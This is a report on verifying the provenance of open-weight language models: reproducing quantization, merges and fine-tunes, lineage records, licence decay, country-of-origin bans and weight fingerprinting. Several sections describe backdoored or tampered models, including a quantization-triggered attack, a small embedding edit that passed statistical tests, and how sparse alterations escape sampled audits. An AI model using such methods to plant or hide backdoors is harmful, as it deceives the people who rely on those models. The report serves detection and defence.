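The volunteer recorded model C as a 4-bit copy of B. Anyone who has B's files can check this by quantizing B again and comparing the result with C. If they match, nobody has to rely on the volunteer's record. Repeating a transformation from its stated inputs in this way is called re-derivation.

Programmers already check ordinary software this way, by recompiling a program from its source code and confirming that the result matches the published file byte for byte. According to Liu and Tsai, this works for over 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a free operating system. Quantized models are far less reproducible.

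### What a signature on a quantized file leaves open

A signature on C shows only that the volunteer published it, since a backdoored copy would pass the same check. The company's signature on B doesn't help, because C's digests don't appear in B's manifest. To confirm that C was made from B, someone has to repeat the quantization or get evidence from trusted hardware that ran it.

Liu and Tsai treat a quantized file as the output of a function:

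```
Q = T(W, recipe, calibration data, other files; environment)
```

- **Q** is the published quantized file, and **T** is the quantizing program, here the one in llama.cpp.
- **W** is the full-precision model that goes into the program.
- The **recipe** is the number format chosen for each tensor.
- The **calibration data** is an "importance matrix", a file of statistics collected by running the model on sample text. It tells the program which weights matter most. Some publishers don't use one.
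- The **other files** are the tokenizer, chat template and metadata, which GGUF packs in with the weights.
- The **environment** is the program's release, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor.

If a publisher leaves out any of these, two honest people can follow the same instructions and get different files.

### A census of popular quantized models

In August 2026 Liu and Tsai checked how many of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face recorded everything needed to repeat the quantization. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. Liu and Tsai read the header of one file from each repository and searched the model card.

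None of the 198 recorded enough information to repeat the derivation. For 148 of them, an outsider could at least obtain the original weights and any importance matrix. That count is generous, because it accepts the weights of the declared base model even when the publisher quantized a fine-tune of it. If the repository has to contain a full-precision GGUF file, the count falls to 111. Only 19 cards listed the llama.cpp release, and 18 of those came from two publishers who use standard templates. No card listed the compiler or the type of processor used for quantizing.

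GGUF has no field for the environment, so no file could have passed based on its metadata alone. The zero therefore reflects the format and publishers' habits, and is weak evidence about whether the files can be reproduced.

### How rounding changes the stored weights

The environment matters because processors can compute a × b + c in two ways. They can multiply, round, add and round again, or they can use a "fused" instruction that rounds only once, at the end. Suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits computes 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. Separate steps round it to 1.02 and give 0, while a fused instruction keeps the exact product until the end and gives 0.0001.

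The compiler usually decides which method a program uses. In the llama.cpp release that Liu and Tsai mainly tested, the default builds keep the steps separate on x86 processors, which most PCs and servers use, and fuse them on arm64 processors, such as those in recent Apple computers.

Such a tiny difference can change the weights stored in the common 4-bit formats. In these formats, a block of weights shares a scale, and the file stores each weight as a small whole number, or code, to be multiplied by that scale. (Some formats also add an offset.) The quantizer tries many scales and keeps the one with the smallest overall error, so when two scales nearly tie, a difference in the last digit can change which one it keeps. For example, a weight of 0.26 gets code 3 with a scale of 0.10 and comes back as 0.30, but with a scale of 0.11 it gets code 2 and comes back as 0.22. The resulting files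 differ even though the error on this weight is 0.04 in both cases.

Liu and Tsai quantized one model of 1.5 billion parameters on both types of processor. The results differed in three of the four formats they tried. They matched in the fourth, an 8-bit format that involves no search for a scale. With fusing turned off, the results matched in all four.

Turning it off has almost no effect on quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%, which is within the measurement error. The test covered only one model and one format. A programmer proposed making this the default in llama.cpp in July 2026, but the project had not adopted the change by September.

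### The trial

For their main trial, Liu and Tsai chose four Qwen models quantized by bartowski, a Hugging Face account that discloses more than most. It publishes the full-precision GGUF file and the importance matrix, and names the llama.cpp release. They tried to reproduce a 4-bit and an 8-bit file for each model. Using only the model cards, they reproduced one of the eight files, an 8-bit one.

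The cards left out two settings. One was the exact recipe. A card would name a standard 4-bit preset, but bartowski had stored some tensors at higher precision than the preset does. The other was whether the build fused its arithmetic. For the 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 335 tensors, the number that matched was:

| | Preset named on the card | Exact format of each tensor |
|---|---|---|
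| Fused (arm64 default) | 140 | 193 |
| Not fused | 260 | 335 |

With both settings supplied, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86. Only the recipe was needed there, because the default x86 build doesn't fuse. Anyone can read the recipe from the published file's header, although a careful verifier would check that it looks sensible before copying it.

On arm64, five of the eight files matched. Two 8-bit files each differed in one tensor, where all-zero blocks had different codes for the same values. The third mismatch was a 4-bit file that failed on both types of processor. It came from an older release whose code varies with the machine it is built on. Liu and Tsai tried six builds, and the best reproduced 170 of the file's 339 tensors.

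"Bit for bit" here refers to the tensors. The program also writes the importance matrix's file path on the publisher's disk into the metadata, so a digest of the whole file could differ even if the tensors match.

Recomputing an importance matrix worked less well. None of the 186 entries came out identical, even with the same model, the same text and the stated release. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, yet quantizing with the new matrix changed 141 of the 335 tensors. A publisher who uses an importance matrix therefore has to supply the file itself, not just instructions for making it.

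The trial also shows that 0 out of 198 doesn't mean the files are irreproducible. Three of the files that matched are among the 198, and a verifier could have reproduced them by guessing that bartowski used an ordinary x86 build. Nobody knows how many of the others could be reproduced by guessing. A match is convincing however the verifier found the settings, but a mismatch could mean either tampering or a wrong guess.

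The trial's main weakness is that bartowski made every file in it, including those in a further test on an IBM Granite model. Publishers who disclose less, or who use their own quantizing tools, would probably do worse.

### Tampering with the inputs

Re-derivation cannot detect a tampered original. If B already contains a backdoor, a faithful copy of B may well contain it too, and the check will pass. Liu and Tsai also discuss *Mind the Gap*, an attack in which the publisher prepares full-precision weights that behave normally until somebody quantizes them. The person who quantizes them does nothing wrong, and everyone who repeats the step gets the same harmful file.

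Similarly, a manifest can show which importance matrix the publisher used, but not that the publisher chose it in good faith.

### Why a close match is not enough

If honestly made copies can differ slightly, a checker could accept any copy that is close enough. Liu and Tsai tested this idea. In their main comparison, fusing changed 0.22% of the weights in a 4-bit file, typically by about 1.4% of the tensor's standard deviation. Moving a weight's code up or down by one typically changed the weight by 27% of that standard deviation, roughly twenty times as much. Counting the large changes therefore distinguishes crude tampering from rounding.

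But a verifier who doesn't know the publisher's environment has to allow for the largest difference that could arise without tampering. With that allowance, about two million weights in the 1.5-billion-parameter model could be altered without detection, or just under 0.2% of those stored in the 4-bit format.

A targeted edit needs to change far fewer weights. Each token has a row of weights in the model's embedding table, and in the model Liu and Tsai edited, the same row helps determine how likely the token is to come next. By making small changes to a single row, they got the model to say that the opposite of hot is "hot". The edit passed all their statistical tests, but an exact comparison would have detected it. The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried, which is enough to show that the tests can't be relied on.

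The same objection applies to the quantization record in Sharif's draft. The record gives an expected rounding error for each layer, and a small, well-placed edit to the weights could stay within that error.

### Checking a random sample

A verifier could save work by re-deriving only some of the file. If an attacker has altered m of its N blocks and the verifier checks k of them at random, her chance of finding at least one is

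1 − (1 − m/N)^k

A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million "superblocks" of 256 weights each. If the attacker altered 0.1% of them, 1,000 checks would give a 63% chance of detection. A 95% chance requires:

| Altered superblocks | Share of the file | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 270,000 | 1% | 299 |
| 27,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 100 | 0.0004% | about 800,000 |
| 1 | 0.000004% | about 26 million |

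The last row doesn't use the formula, because the formula lets the verifier pick the same block twice and is inaccurate when she has to check most of the file. Without repeats, she would need to check 95% of it.

The attacker decides how much to alter, so the bottom rows of the table matter most. An embedding row in the 1.5-billion-parameter model has 1,536 weights, which fill six of the model's roughly six million superblocks, so a verifier would have to check 39% of the model to have a 95% chance of catching the "hot" edit.

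She also needs the original weights for every block she checks. With an ordinary digest of the original, she can authenticate them only by downloading all the weights, about 14 GB for the larger model. Once she has done that, she might as well repeat the entire quantization, which runs on an ordinary processor. Liu and Tsai suggest that a few independent people repeat each quantization and publish signed results in a public log, so that most users can look up the results instead of repeating the work.

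### Conversion, merging and pruning

Format conversion should be the easiest derivation to repeat, since it involves little or no arithmetic. Liu and Tsai tested it on one model and reproduced bartowski's 16-bit GGUF file exactly from Qwen's original checkpoint. A newer version of the converter produced the same tensors but different metadata.

Merging is mostly multiplication and addition, and it can be fully repeatable on a CPU. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a comparison of merging methods, reports exactly reproducible merges on the CPU, although running the merged models on a GPU was not reproducible to the last bit. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes using re-derivation as a safety check on a 35-billion-parameter model made partly by merging. The developers averaged the parents' weights at 32-bit precision, converted the result back to the parents' format and saved it. They then recomputed a sample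 of the tensors and required an exact match with the saved file. An outsider with both parents could run the same check.

The recipe for a merge still has to be precise. The method in *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) should give the same answer whatever order the parents are listed in, but the merged changes differed by up to 0.19% in 32-bit arithmetic. The difference almost vanished in 64-bit arithmetic. The paper recommends comparing the models' accuracy instead of their weights. That is fine for confirming a research result, but a backdoor might not affect accuracy, so recording the order of the parents would be safer.

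Naming the tool also matters, because two tools can produce different weights from the same merge instructions. In *BrainSurgery*, Barmina, Pirchert and colleagues (2026) describe a program that carries out merges, pruning and other edits from a short written plan, which anyone can run again. They compared its merges with those of MergeKit, an established merging tool, using the same models and proportions. The two versions scored measurably differently in 6 of 27 comparisons on standard tests. The average gap was only 0.23 percentage points, but the digests of the two versions would not have matched.

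Pruning involves choosing what to remove and then removing it. Removing whole layers is easy to check, because the remaining tensors should be identical to the parent's. Choosing what to remove may depend on running the model on sample data, which could be as hard to reproduce as an importance matrix. A publisher can make it unnecessary to reproduce the choice by listing exactly what was removed. When Barmina and colleagues repeated the edits of an existing pruning tool, all 36 test comparisons matched.

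### Fine-tuning

Repeating a fine-tune is much harder. Training adds up enormous quantities of numbers, and the rounding depends on the order in which they are added. In an example from *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), adding 0.000001 to 100 million in 32-bit arithmetic and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting first gives 0.000001. A GPU has many parts working at once and often adds their results in whatever order they finish, which can change from run to run. The rounding differences build up over thousands of steps. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs with the same settings can end in meaningfully different models.

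Training software can force a fixed order, but parts of the GPU then have to wait for one another. Qiang and colleagues report that the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used routine, can reduce the speed of a main training step by up to 37.9%. Their better scheduling made that step up to 1.28 times as fast.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) give the most useful measurements for fine-tuning as a whole in *ReplayAudit*. They trained adapters for models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, replayed 2,100 steps and got bit-identical results every time. With a 7-billion-parameter model, training took 13.4% longer on short texts and 49.9% longer on texts four times the length. Nearly all of the extra time came from enforcing a fixed order; hashing and recording the results added less than 1%.

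The replay needs the same type of GPU and the same software. The optimizer, which computes how far to move each weight, keeps running averages from earlier steps. Besides the saved weights, a verifier needs these averages, the state of the random number generator, and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data.

Xia and colleagues also tested their system on a dishonest run of 100 steps, with false records at steps 19 and 35 and a skipped update at step 51. A random audit caught the false record at step 35 and stopped there, without reaching step 51. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training.

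They tried to improve the odds of checking a bad step by concentrating on steps with unusual training statistics. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but increased it by 38% with skipped updates, which didn't look unusual. In each case they set the number of checks using their knowledge of where the tampering was, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

### Repeating training on different hardware

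A run that is repeatable on one machine may still give different results on another. PyTorch, the most common training software, guarantees repeatable results only within one release and on one platform.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a model of 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone can repeat any training step exactly on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary CPU. Their software fixes the order of every sum, never fuses multiplication with addition, and generates random numbers that don't depend on the hardware. They published all the training data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a digest for every step.

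Without hashing, training ran about 5.2 times slower than with ordinary software on six machines with eight GPUs each, and 6.8 times slower on one machine. With a hash computed at every step, as in the actual run, training on six machines was about 6.7 times slower.

Repeating the run on one such GPU would take about two and a half years, so Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing its roughly 81,000 steps among many volunteers. This could work for a well-known model, if enough people take part. Until they have checked every step, the remaining ones could hide something, and the team notes that a few data points may be enough to plant a backdoor. A complete audit would show exactly which data went into the model, but people would still have to judge whether the data was harmless.

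The slowdown from deterministic training may well shrink. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes deterministic training from start to finish with "minimal performance overhead", though it gives no figure. Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, avoid the problem of addition order in a different way. Reinforcement learning uses one program to generate answers and another to learn from them, and the two should assign identical probabilities to the same text. Forcing both to add in the same order could reduce training speed by up to 91%. Zhu and colleagues instead rearranged the work to avoid some sums and converted others to whole numbers, which give the same total in any order. Their system took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long per step as the unmodified programs. They tested only whether the two programs agree within one run,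 but the method ought to help an outsider repeat the run too.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls bit-exact reproducibility of large models a "tractable engineering problem". That looks right for fine-tuning on matching hardware, where the overhead is already modest, but the claim is still aspirational for training large models across different kinds of hardware.

### What a manifest has to bind

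For anyone to repeat a derivation, its manifest needs the digests of the parents and the result, the exact release of the tool, the build settings and the type of processor. The rest depends on the operation:

| Operation | What else the manifest needs |
|---|---|
| Format conversion | The target format and precision |
| Quantization | The format of each tensor, the digest of the importance matrix (or "none"), and the tokenizer, template and metadata |
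| Merging | The order and share of each parent, the precision of intermediate sums, the rounding rule and any random seed |
| Pruning | An exact list of what was removed |
| Fine-tuning | The data in order, all training settings, the full starting state, the type and number of GPUs, and the library versions |

The settings for fine-tuning can be very detailed. The instructions on vLLM's *Reproducibility* page for making one kind of reinforcement learning repeatable are to uninstall FlashAttention-3, add three options to the command and set three environment variables. If a publisher forgot to record one of these steps, an honest attempt to repeat the derivation might fail.

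Existing record formats have room for most of this but don't require it. Liu and Tsai point out that SLSA could hold both the importance matrix and the build settings. The August 2026 version of Sharif's draft identifies the quantizing program by its digest, but someone with a different computer can't learn from a digest how to build an equivalent program.

A complete manifest is also of little use to people who can't get the inputs. The company can publish a digest of the customer records it used to fine-tune B, but not the records themselves. Outsiders could therefore repeat the step from B to C but not the one from A to B. If the lab quantized its closed model, Z, and signed a perfect manifest, only someone with access to the weights could check it. Xia and colleagues' method likewise requires the auditor to see the model and the training data. The protected hardware that Jin and colleagues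 use avoids this, but the customer then has to trust the hardware.

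## What happens to open weights after release

By publishing model A, the lab gives up the control it keeps over its closed model, Z. After that, it can only sign A's files so that people can recognise them, track what others build from A, and try to persuade users to replace a faulty version.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses two OpenAI models to show how open and closed models differ after release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

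### The base-model field

On Hugging Face, a model's parentage usually consists of a few lines at the top of its model card. For B, the company might write:

```
base_model: the-lab/model-A
base_model_relation: finetune
license: apache-2.0
```

The site turns the first two lines into a tag and lists B on A's page as a fine-tune. The field is optional and contains a repository name instead of a digest, so it would not change if the lab replaced the files in A's repository.

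Xu and colleagues, who mapped derivation links across Hugging Face, found this field too patchy to use alone. They also searched model cards for links and for phrases such as "fine-tuned from", and looked for name endings such as "-GGUF" that usually mark a quantized copy. To test the method, they had GPT-5 list the parents of models in 417 repositories. Their software found 93.8% of the parents on GPT-5's list, and 94.2% of the links it found matched the list. It did worse on models for which GPT-5 found no parent, reporting one for 31% of them. The software and GPT-5 relied on the same public pages, so neither could detect a parent that an uploader had concealed.

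Other counts of model families are less detailed. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had the largest ecosystem on Hugging Face in March 2026. Xu and colleagues also cite concurrent work that found licences drift toward more permissive terms within model families.

### How quickly licence restrictions disappear

Some licences forbid harmful uses of a model, such as surveillance or writing malware. Xu and colleagues examined whether those terms still appeared on the pages of derived models. Their snapshot from October 2025 covers 2,142,823 repositories and 1,033,781 derivation links. They started from 1,916 models that had such terms and no recorded parent, and followed 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away.

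The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. On the fitted curve, the share after h steps is roughly

share = 0.5^(h / 1.31)

which gives 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. If A's licence forbade surveillance and a thousand chains of models descended from it, about 590 of the first-generation models, such as B, would still show the term. So would about 350 of the second generation, such as C, and about 205 of the third.

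Xu and colleagues also measured how often an outsider could tell from public pages whether a restriction applied. A model with a clearly permissive licence can pass this test even though the restriction has gone. A model fails if its own licence is missing or unrecognised, and usually also if an ancestor's is. The share that passed was 38% after one step, above half for some of the next few steps, 26% after six and 9% after seven. They call seven steps the "governance horizon" because it is the first depth at which no more than 20% pass.

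Most direct children already fail the test, and a threshold of 40% would shorten the horizon from seven steps to one. The 38% figure is probably more important than the seven-step horizon, because far more models are one or two steps from their source than seven.

For comparison, Xu and colleagues also examined PyPI, where each software package lists its dependencies in machine-readable form. They started from packages under the GPL, a licence that requires derived works to keep the same terms, and scored licences from 1 (strictest) to 0 (permissive). The average score fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth. They conclude that restrictions disappear because of how people reuse weights, rather than because of openness itself.

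The comparison only partly supports this. The clear difference is that the PyPI figures level off. But the first drop on PyPI is at least as steep as the one among models, and an average strictness score is a different measure from a share of models. A package that only uses another may also be entitled to a permissive licence.

### Filling in missing licences

Xu and colleagues simulated what would happen if Hugging Face filled in missing licences. Under inheritance, a model without a licence takes the strictest one among its ancestors. Under mandatory declaration, every model covered by the policy gets an answer, and one with no licensed ancestor counts as restricted by default. The average horizon, in steps, was:

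| Share of unlicensed models covered | Inheritance | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | over 30 | over 30 |

At 75%, the results varied enormously with which models the policy happened to cover, from 7 or 8 steps to more than 30.

The two policies do equally well at full coverage, because the horizon counts only descendants of restricted models, which always have something to inherit. The gap therefore doesn't come from families with no licensed ancestor, which is the explanation given. Mandatory declaration does better when enforcement is incomplete, as it should be expected to be on a site with over two million repositories. But a default of "restricted" labels models without evidence and would mislabel those whose makers wanted no restrictions, a drawback the simulation doesn't show.

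All these figures depend on licence text. The software searched for phrases such as "must not" near words for particular harms, and it agreed with a human-checked classification for 95% of 200 licences. But a stated restriction may be unenforceable, and a missing one may still be legally binding. If the company left B's licence blank but named A as the parent, the study would count B as a failure even though a reader could follow the link to A's terms. The study therefore measures how reliably uploaders restate terms more than whether the lineage survives. It also covers one site at one moment.

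### Withdrawing files and revoking signatures

A lab that finds a serious flaw in A can delete the files from its Hugging Face page, but existing copies keep working and other accounts can upload them again. Deletion also removes evidence, because nobody can repeat the step from A to B without A's files. The lab should at least leave the signed manifest and a warning in place, so people can still identify their copies. It should also keep the account, since a stranger might otherwise register the name.

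A's signature will always match the files, so revoking it means telling people to stop relying on it. This works only if their software checks for such notices. Revoking the key instead would cast doubt on the lab's other releases, and makes no sense with Sigstore's single-use keys.

A signed, dated list of withdrawn digests would be more precise, if verification software checked it before accepting a model. The list would not affect B and C on its own, because they have different digests and other people signed them.

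For derivatives, the lab can only warn people. To warn them directly, it has to know which models descend from A and who is responsible for each one.

### Tracing a backdoor from A to B and C

Suppose the lab discovers that somebody planted a backdoor in A through its training data. If everyone has published the lineage records described earlier, the search goes like this:

1. The lab signs a warning that contains A's digest, 9b1f...
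2. It searches all published records for that digest in the parents field. It finds Record 2, which leads to B, and the record for E, another company's fine-tune of A.
3. It searches for B's digest, 51ae..., and finds Record 3, which leads to C. It also finds the hobbyist's merge of B and E.
4. It repeats the search for each new model until it finds no more children.

Finding the models derived from a given model requires an index, because each model's record identifies its parents but not its children. Hugging Face's base-model tags provide an index by name, but there does not appear to be a public one by digest.

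The search identifies models that may contain the backdoor. Fine-tuning may have weakened it in B, and rounding may have changed it in C. If the lab knows the trigger phrase, it can test both models within minutes, though a negative result would not rule out a slightly different trigger. Without the phrase, ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor, and a cautious user would stop using both models.

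Correcting A doesn't repair its descendants. The company has to fine-tune the corrected A to make a new B, and the volunteer then has to quantize that B. The cloud host that sells access to C made no new model, so it appears in none of the records. The host has to compare the digest of the file it runs with the list of suspect models, and its customers depend on it to do so.

If the company never wrote Record 2, the lab can still find B as long as B's model card names A. But the lab can't tell which version of A the company used, which matters if only one version has the backdoor. If the company also left the base-model field blank, the lab can't trace A to B or C, even though the volunteer's own record is perfect. She might read the warning about A and reasonably think it didn't apply to her.

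Tools that infer a model's parentage from its weights could find some descendants that the records miss, but only among published models. They would not find a fine-tune that a company keeps on its private servers.

The warning therefore has to be public, so that people who have copies can check their own files. But publishing the trigger for A would also give a working attack to anyone who finds an unrepaired copy. The developer of a closed model can avoid this by correcting the fault before announcing it. A lab that has released open weights could publish the digest first and send the trigger privately to the modifiers it knows, but on present records it would fail to reach most modifiers.

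### Banning models by country of origin

Governments have begun to write rules that depend on where a model came from. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They warned that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They compared such models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove, and argued that the models would be harder to find.

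Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* that the chairmen made twelve recommendations. These include a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, a standard for where models come from, and an AI bill of materials. A narrower ban has been in place since October, when the Department of Homeland Security ordered DeepSeek's technology off federal civilian agencies' systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

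The best argument for such rules is that testing can't rule out a backdoor in a model, so it is reasonable to care who trained it. In a letter reported by Semafor, Senator Tom Cotton wrote that Chinese open-weight models may contain backdoors. He also wrote, correctly, that auditing gives only limited assurance.

The label "Chinese" is hard to apply to a model with several makers. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, lists NVIDIA's Nemotron among American-made open models, but more than half of the Nemotron models in Chang and colleagues' count started from Qwen, a Chinese model. A ban on Chinese models based only on the publisher would allow all of the Nemotron models. A ban based on the origin of the weights would bar those built on Qwen, and one that also covered training on a Chinese model's outputs might bar more.

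To show that it complied with a rule that follows the weights, a contractor would need the digest of the model it runs and an unbroken chain of records back to a model trained from random weights. The digest is easy to get for a model on the contractor's own machines, but a contractor that buys access from a cloud host may not have the files. Few contractors could produce the chain of records. A bill of materials would help only if it had to identify parent models by digest, which existing formats leave optional.

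Enforcers would also have to decide what to do about models with no recorded parent. Allowing them would let anyone evade the ban by leaving the parent field blank, but forbidding them would exclude many harmless models, including some trained from scratch. Since the field is voluntary, a ban also gives uploaders a reason to stop naming Qwen as a parent, which would make the records needed for enforcement less complete.

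As a milder alternative, the Trump administration has considered requiring US companies to disclose their use of Chinese AI models. According to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, would have to do so on their websites. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. Unlike Airbnb, a company that buys a chatbot from a supplier may not know which model it runs on.

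Tom's Hardware suggested in August 2026 that downloadable weights could make an outright US ban on Chinese models nearly impossible. It also quoted David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accusing the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. A ban would affect many users, because the three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese.

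An August 2026 article in Just Security opposed both a ban and inaction, and called for gathering more evidence about the risks. Tech Policy Press called banning open models "a terrible idea" but wanted their developers to be subject to risk-reduction rules. A limit on federal contractors seems much more workable than a general ban because the government can require records and inspect files as a condition of the contract, though it would still mostly catch contractors who are honest and keep good records.

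### Export controls

China's draft export controls avoid most of this problem. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. It covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, so it mainly controls who receives the weights and leaves a company free to serve customers abroad from machines in China.

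To use the exemption, an exporter would have to show that a checkpoint was public by a particular date. A digest in a public log would be good evidence of the date, if the files were also available for download. Derivatives are harder to assess. If a Chinese company fine-tuned a public model with a restricted technique, a lineage record would show that the parent was exempt but not whether the improvement was. The ministry would have to examine the training method, and it could easily reach different decisions about similar models from two companies.

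The draft could still overreach, because companies that can't tell whether a new model needs a licence may delay releases or stop publishing weights. China's commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. In the meantime, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

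Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so US export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. The paper opens with an example involving closed models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

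The order took effect because Anthropic still had custody, and it needed no evidence of lineage. It also cut off Americans, whom it was not meant to affect. No similar order could have switched off an open model. For open weights, the evidence an enforcer needs depends on where it tries to intervene:

| Where | Evidence needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, before release | Who has the weights, and any controlled parent | Does nothing about models already published |
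| A hub | Digests of controlled models, and the lineage of their derivatives | A trivial change to a file gives it a new digest, and other sites can host it |
| A cloud host | The digest and lineage of every model it runs | Users can move to a foreign host or their own machines |

Control before release is the most effective but also the most intrusive. A Just Security article on software export bans argues that developers would have to check their users' identities, which would destroy open access, and that such controls do little about misuse at home. Another Just Security article predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world toward Chinese models. That seems likely as long as Chinese labs keep publishing good ones.

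Tech Policy Press warns that broad restrictions could also drive developers to other jurisdictions and make it harder for governments to trace models. In the United States, controls raise the constitutional question of whether weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the answer unclear but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections anyway.

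## Inferring a model's parent from its weights or outputs

If a company never recorded that model B came from model A, or if it signed a record that lists a different parent, the remaining evidence is in the models themselves. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so anyone with both sets of files can measure how closely B's weights resemble A's. Someone who can only send prompts to B has less evidence, although a fine-tuned model's outputs also tend to resemble its parent's.

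Researchers call a statistic used to infer a model's parent a fingerprint. Unlike a human fingerprint, which identifies one person, most model fingerprints identify a family of models. The methods differ mainly in whether they need access to weights, outputs or both.

### An independence test on weights

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a test of whether two models began training from independent random weights. The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test may reject, is that they did. Models with separate random starts count as independent even if their developers used the same data or distilled one from the other's outputs. The test is therefore designed to detect descent through weights, not distillation.

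It relies on the order of the neurons. Reordering a layer's neurons doesn't change what a model computes, so training from random weights gives no neuron a reason to end up in a particular position. If two models are independent, neuron 1 in the first is no more likely to resemble neuron 1 in the second than neuron 500. Fine-tuning, by contrast, leaves the neurons where they were. The test has four steps:

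1. Take the same layer from both models and pair up their neurons so that the paired neurons are as similar as possible.
2. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order, with neuron 1 paired with neuron 1 and so on.
3. Compute the probability that independent models would follow the order at least this closely. This is the p-value.
4. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

The neurons in two ten-neuron layers can be paired one-to-one in 3,628,800 ways. If the models are independent, all of these are equally likely, so the chance that a pairing exactly follows the original order is about 0.0000003. Real models have dozens of layers with thousands of neurons each, so the p-values for related models are extremely small.

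Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with documented parentage and the Llama-7B architecture. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related. The test found all 69, with p-values too small for the computer to represent (below about 10^-308). When they compared Llama 2 with four independent models, the p-values were between 0.16 and 0.60.

The test even detected that Llemma, a language model for mathematics, was derived from Llama 2, although it had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. That is 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2, which is above the European Commission's one-third threshold for modifiers. Zhu and colleagues also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was not independent of Llama 2-70B.

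These p-values are exact if the training method treats all neurons alike, as most current methods do. Only one of the two models has to be trained this way, so a lab can test its own model against someone else's without knowing how the other was trained. The test would probably miss a copy whose neurons had been reordered, but reordering would not make an independent model look like a copy.

A second version of the test handles models whose neurons have been reordered. In many language models each neuron has two sets of incoming weights, which have to be moved together or the model stops working properly. The test pairs neurons between the two models twice, once using the responses that each set produces, and checks whether the pairings agree. It also works on models of different sizes. Meta had said that it made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, and the test identified which layers of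 the larger model Meta had probably kept.

The second version's p-values have no mathematical guarantee, but across 141 independent pairs they were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data, starting from different random weights, and compared them at four points during training. One of the four p-values was 0.027, which many researchers would call significant. One value that low among four is unremarkable, but it is a good reason to require much smaller p-values before accusing anyone.

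### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco released a free tool, the Model Provenance Kit, alongside its definition of provenance. The kit takes five measurements from the weights:

- the similarities among the rows of weights that represent different tokens
- the sizes of those rows, which partly reflect how common each token was in training
- the weights in the normalisation layers, which keep signals within a manageable range
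- the way the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer
- the cosine similarity between samples of corresponding weights

Cisco's kit combines several comparisons of two models into a score from 0 to 1, and Cisco uses 0.70 as the threshold for calling the models related. The kit also compares tokenizers but leaves the result out of the score because unrelated models often share a tokenizer, as StableLM and Pythia do. A user can compare two models or search a database of about 150 base models for the closest match.

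Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and it misclassified four. All four involved extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers and half the width. Cisco's definition counts such models as derivatives, so all four errors were apparently missed relationships, not false positives. The kit identified every ordinary fine-tune and quantized copy, and correctly classified Open LLaMA and Llama 2 as unrelated.

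This is a good result on a small test. No errors in 56 pairs is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 5%. A user who gets a score of 0.75 also can't calculate how often unrelated models score that high, because the score is not a p-value. Cisco calibrated the weight of each measurement, and if it used the same 111 pairs to do so, the kit will probably do worse on new models.

### Using weights and outputs together

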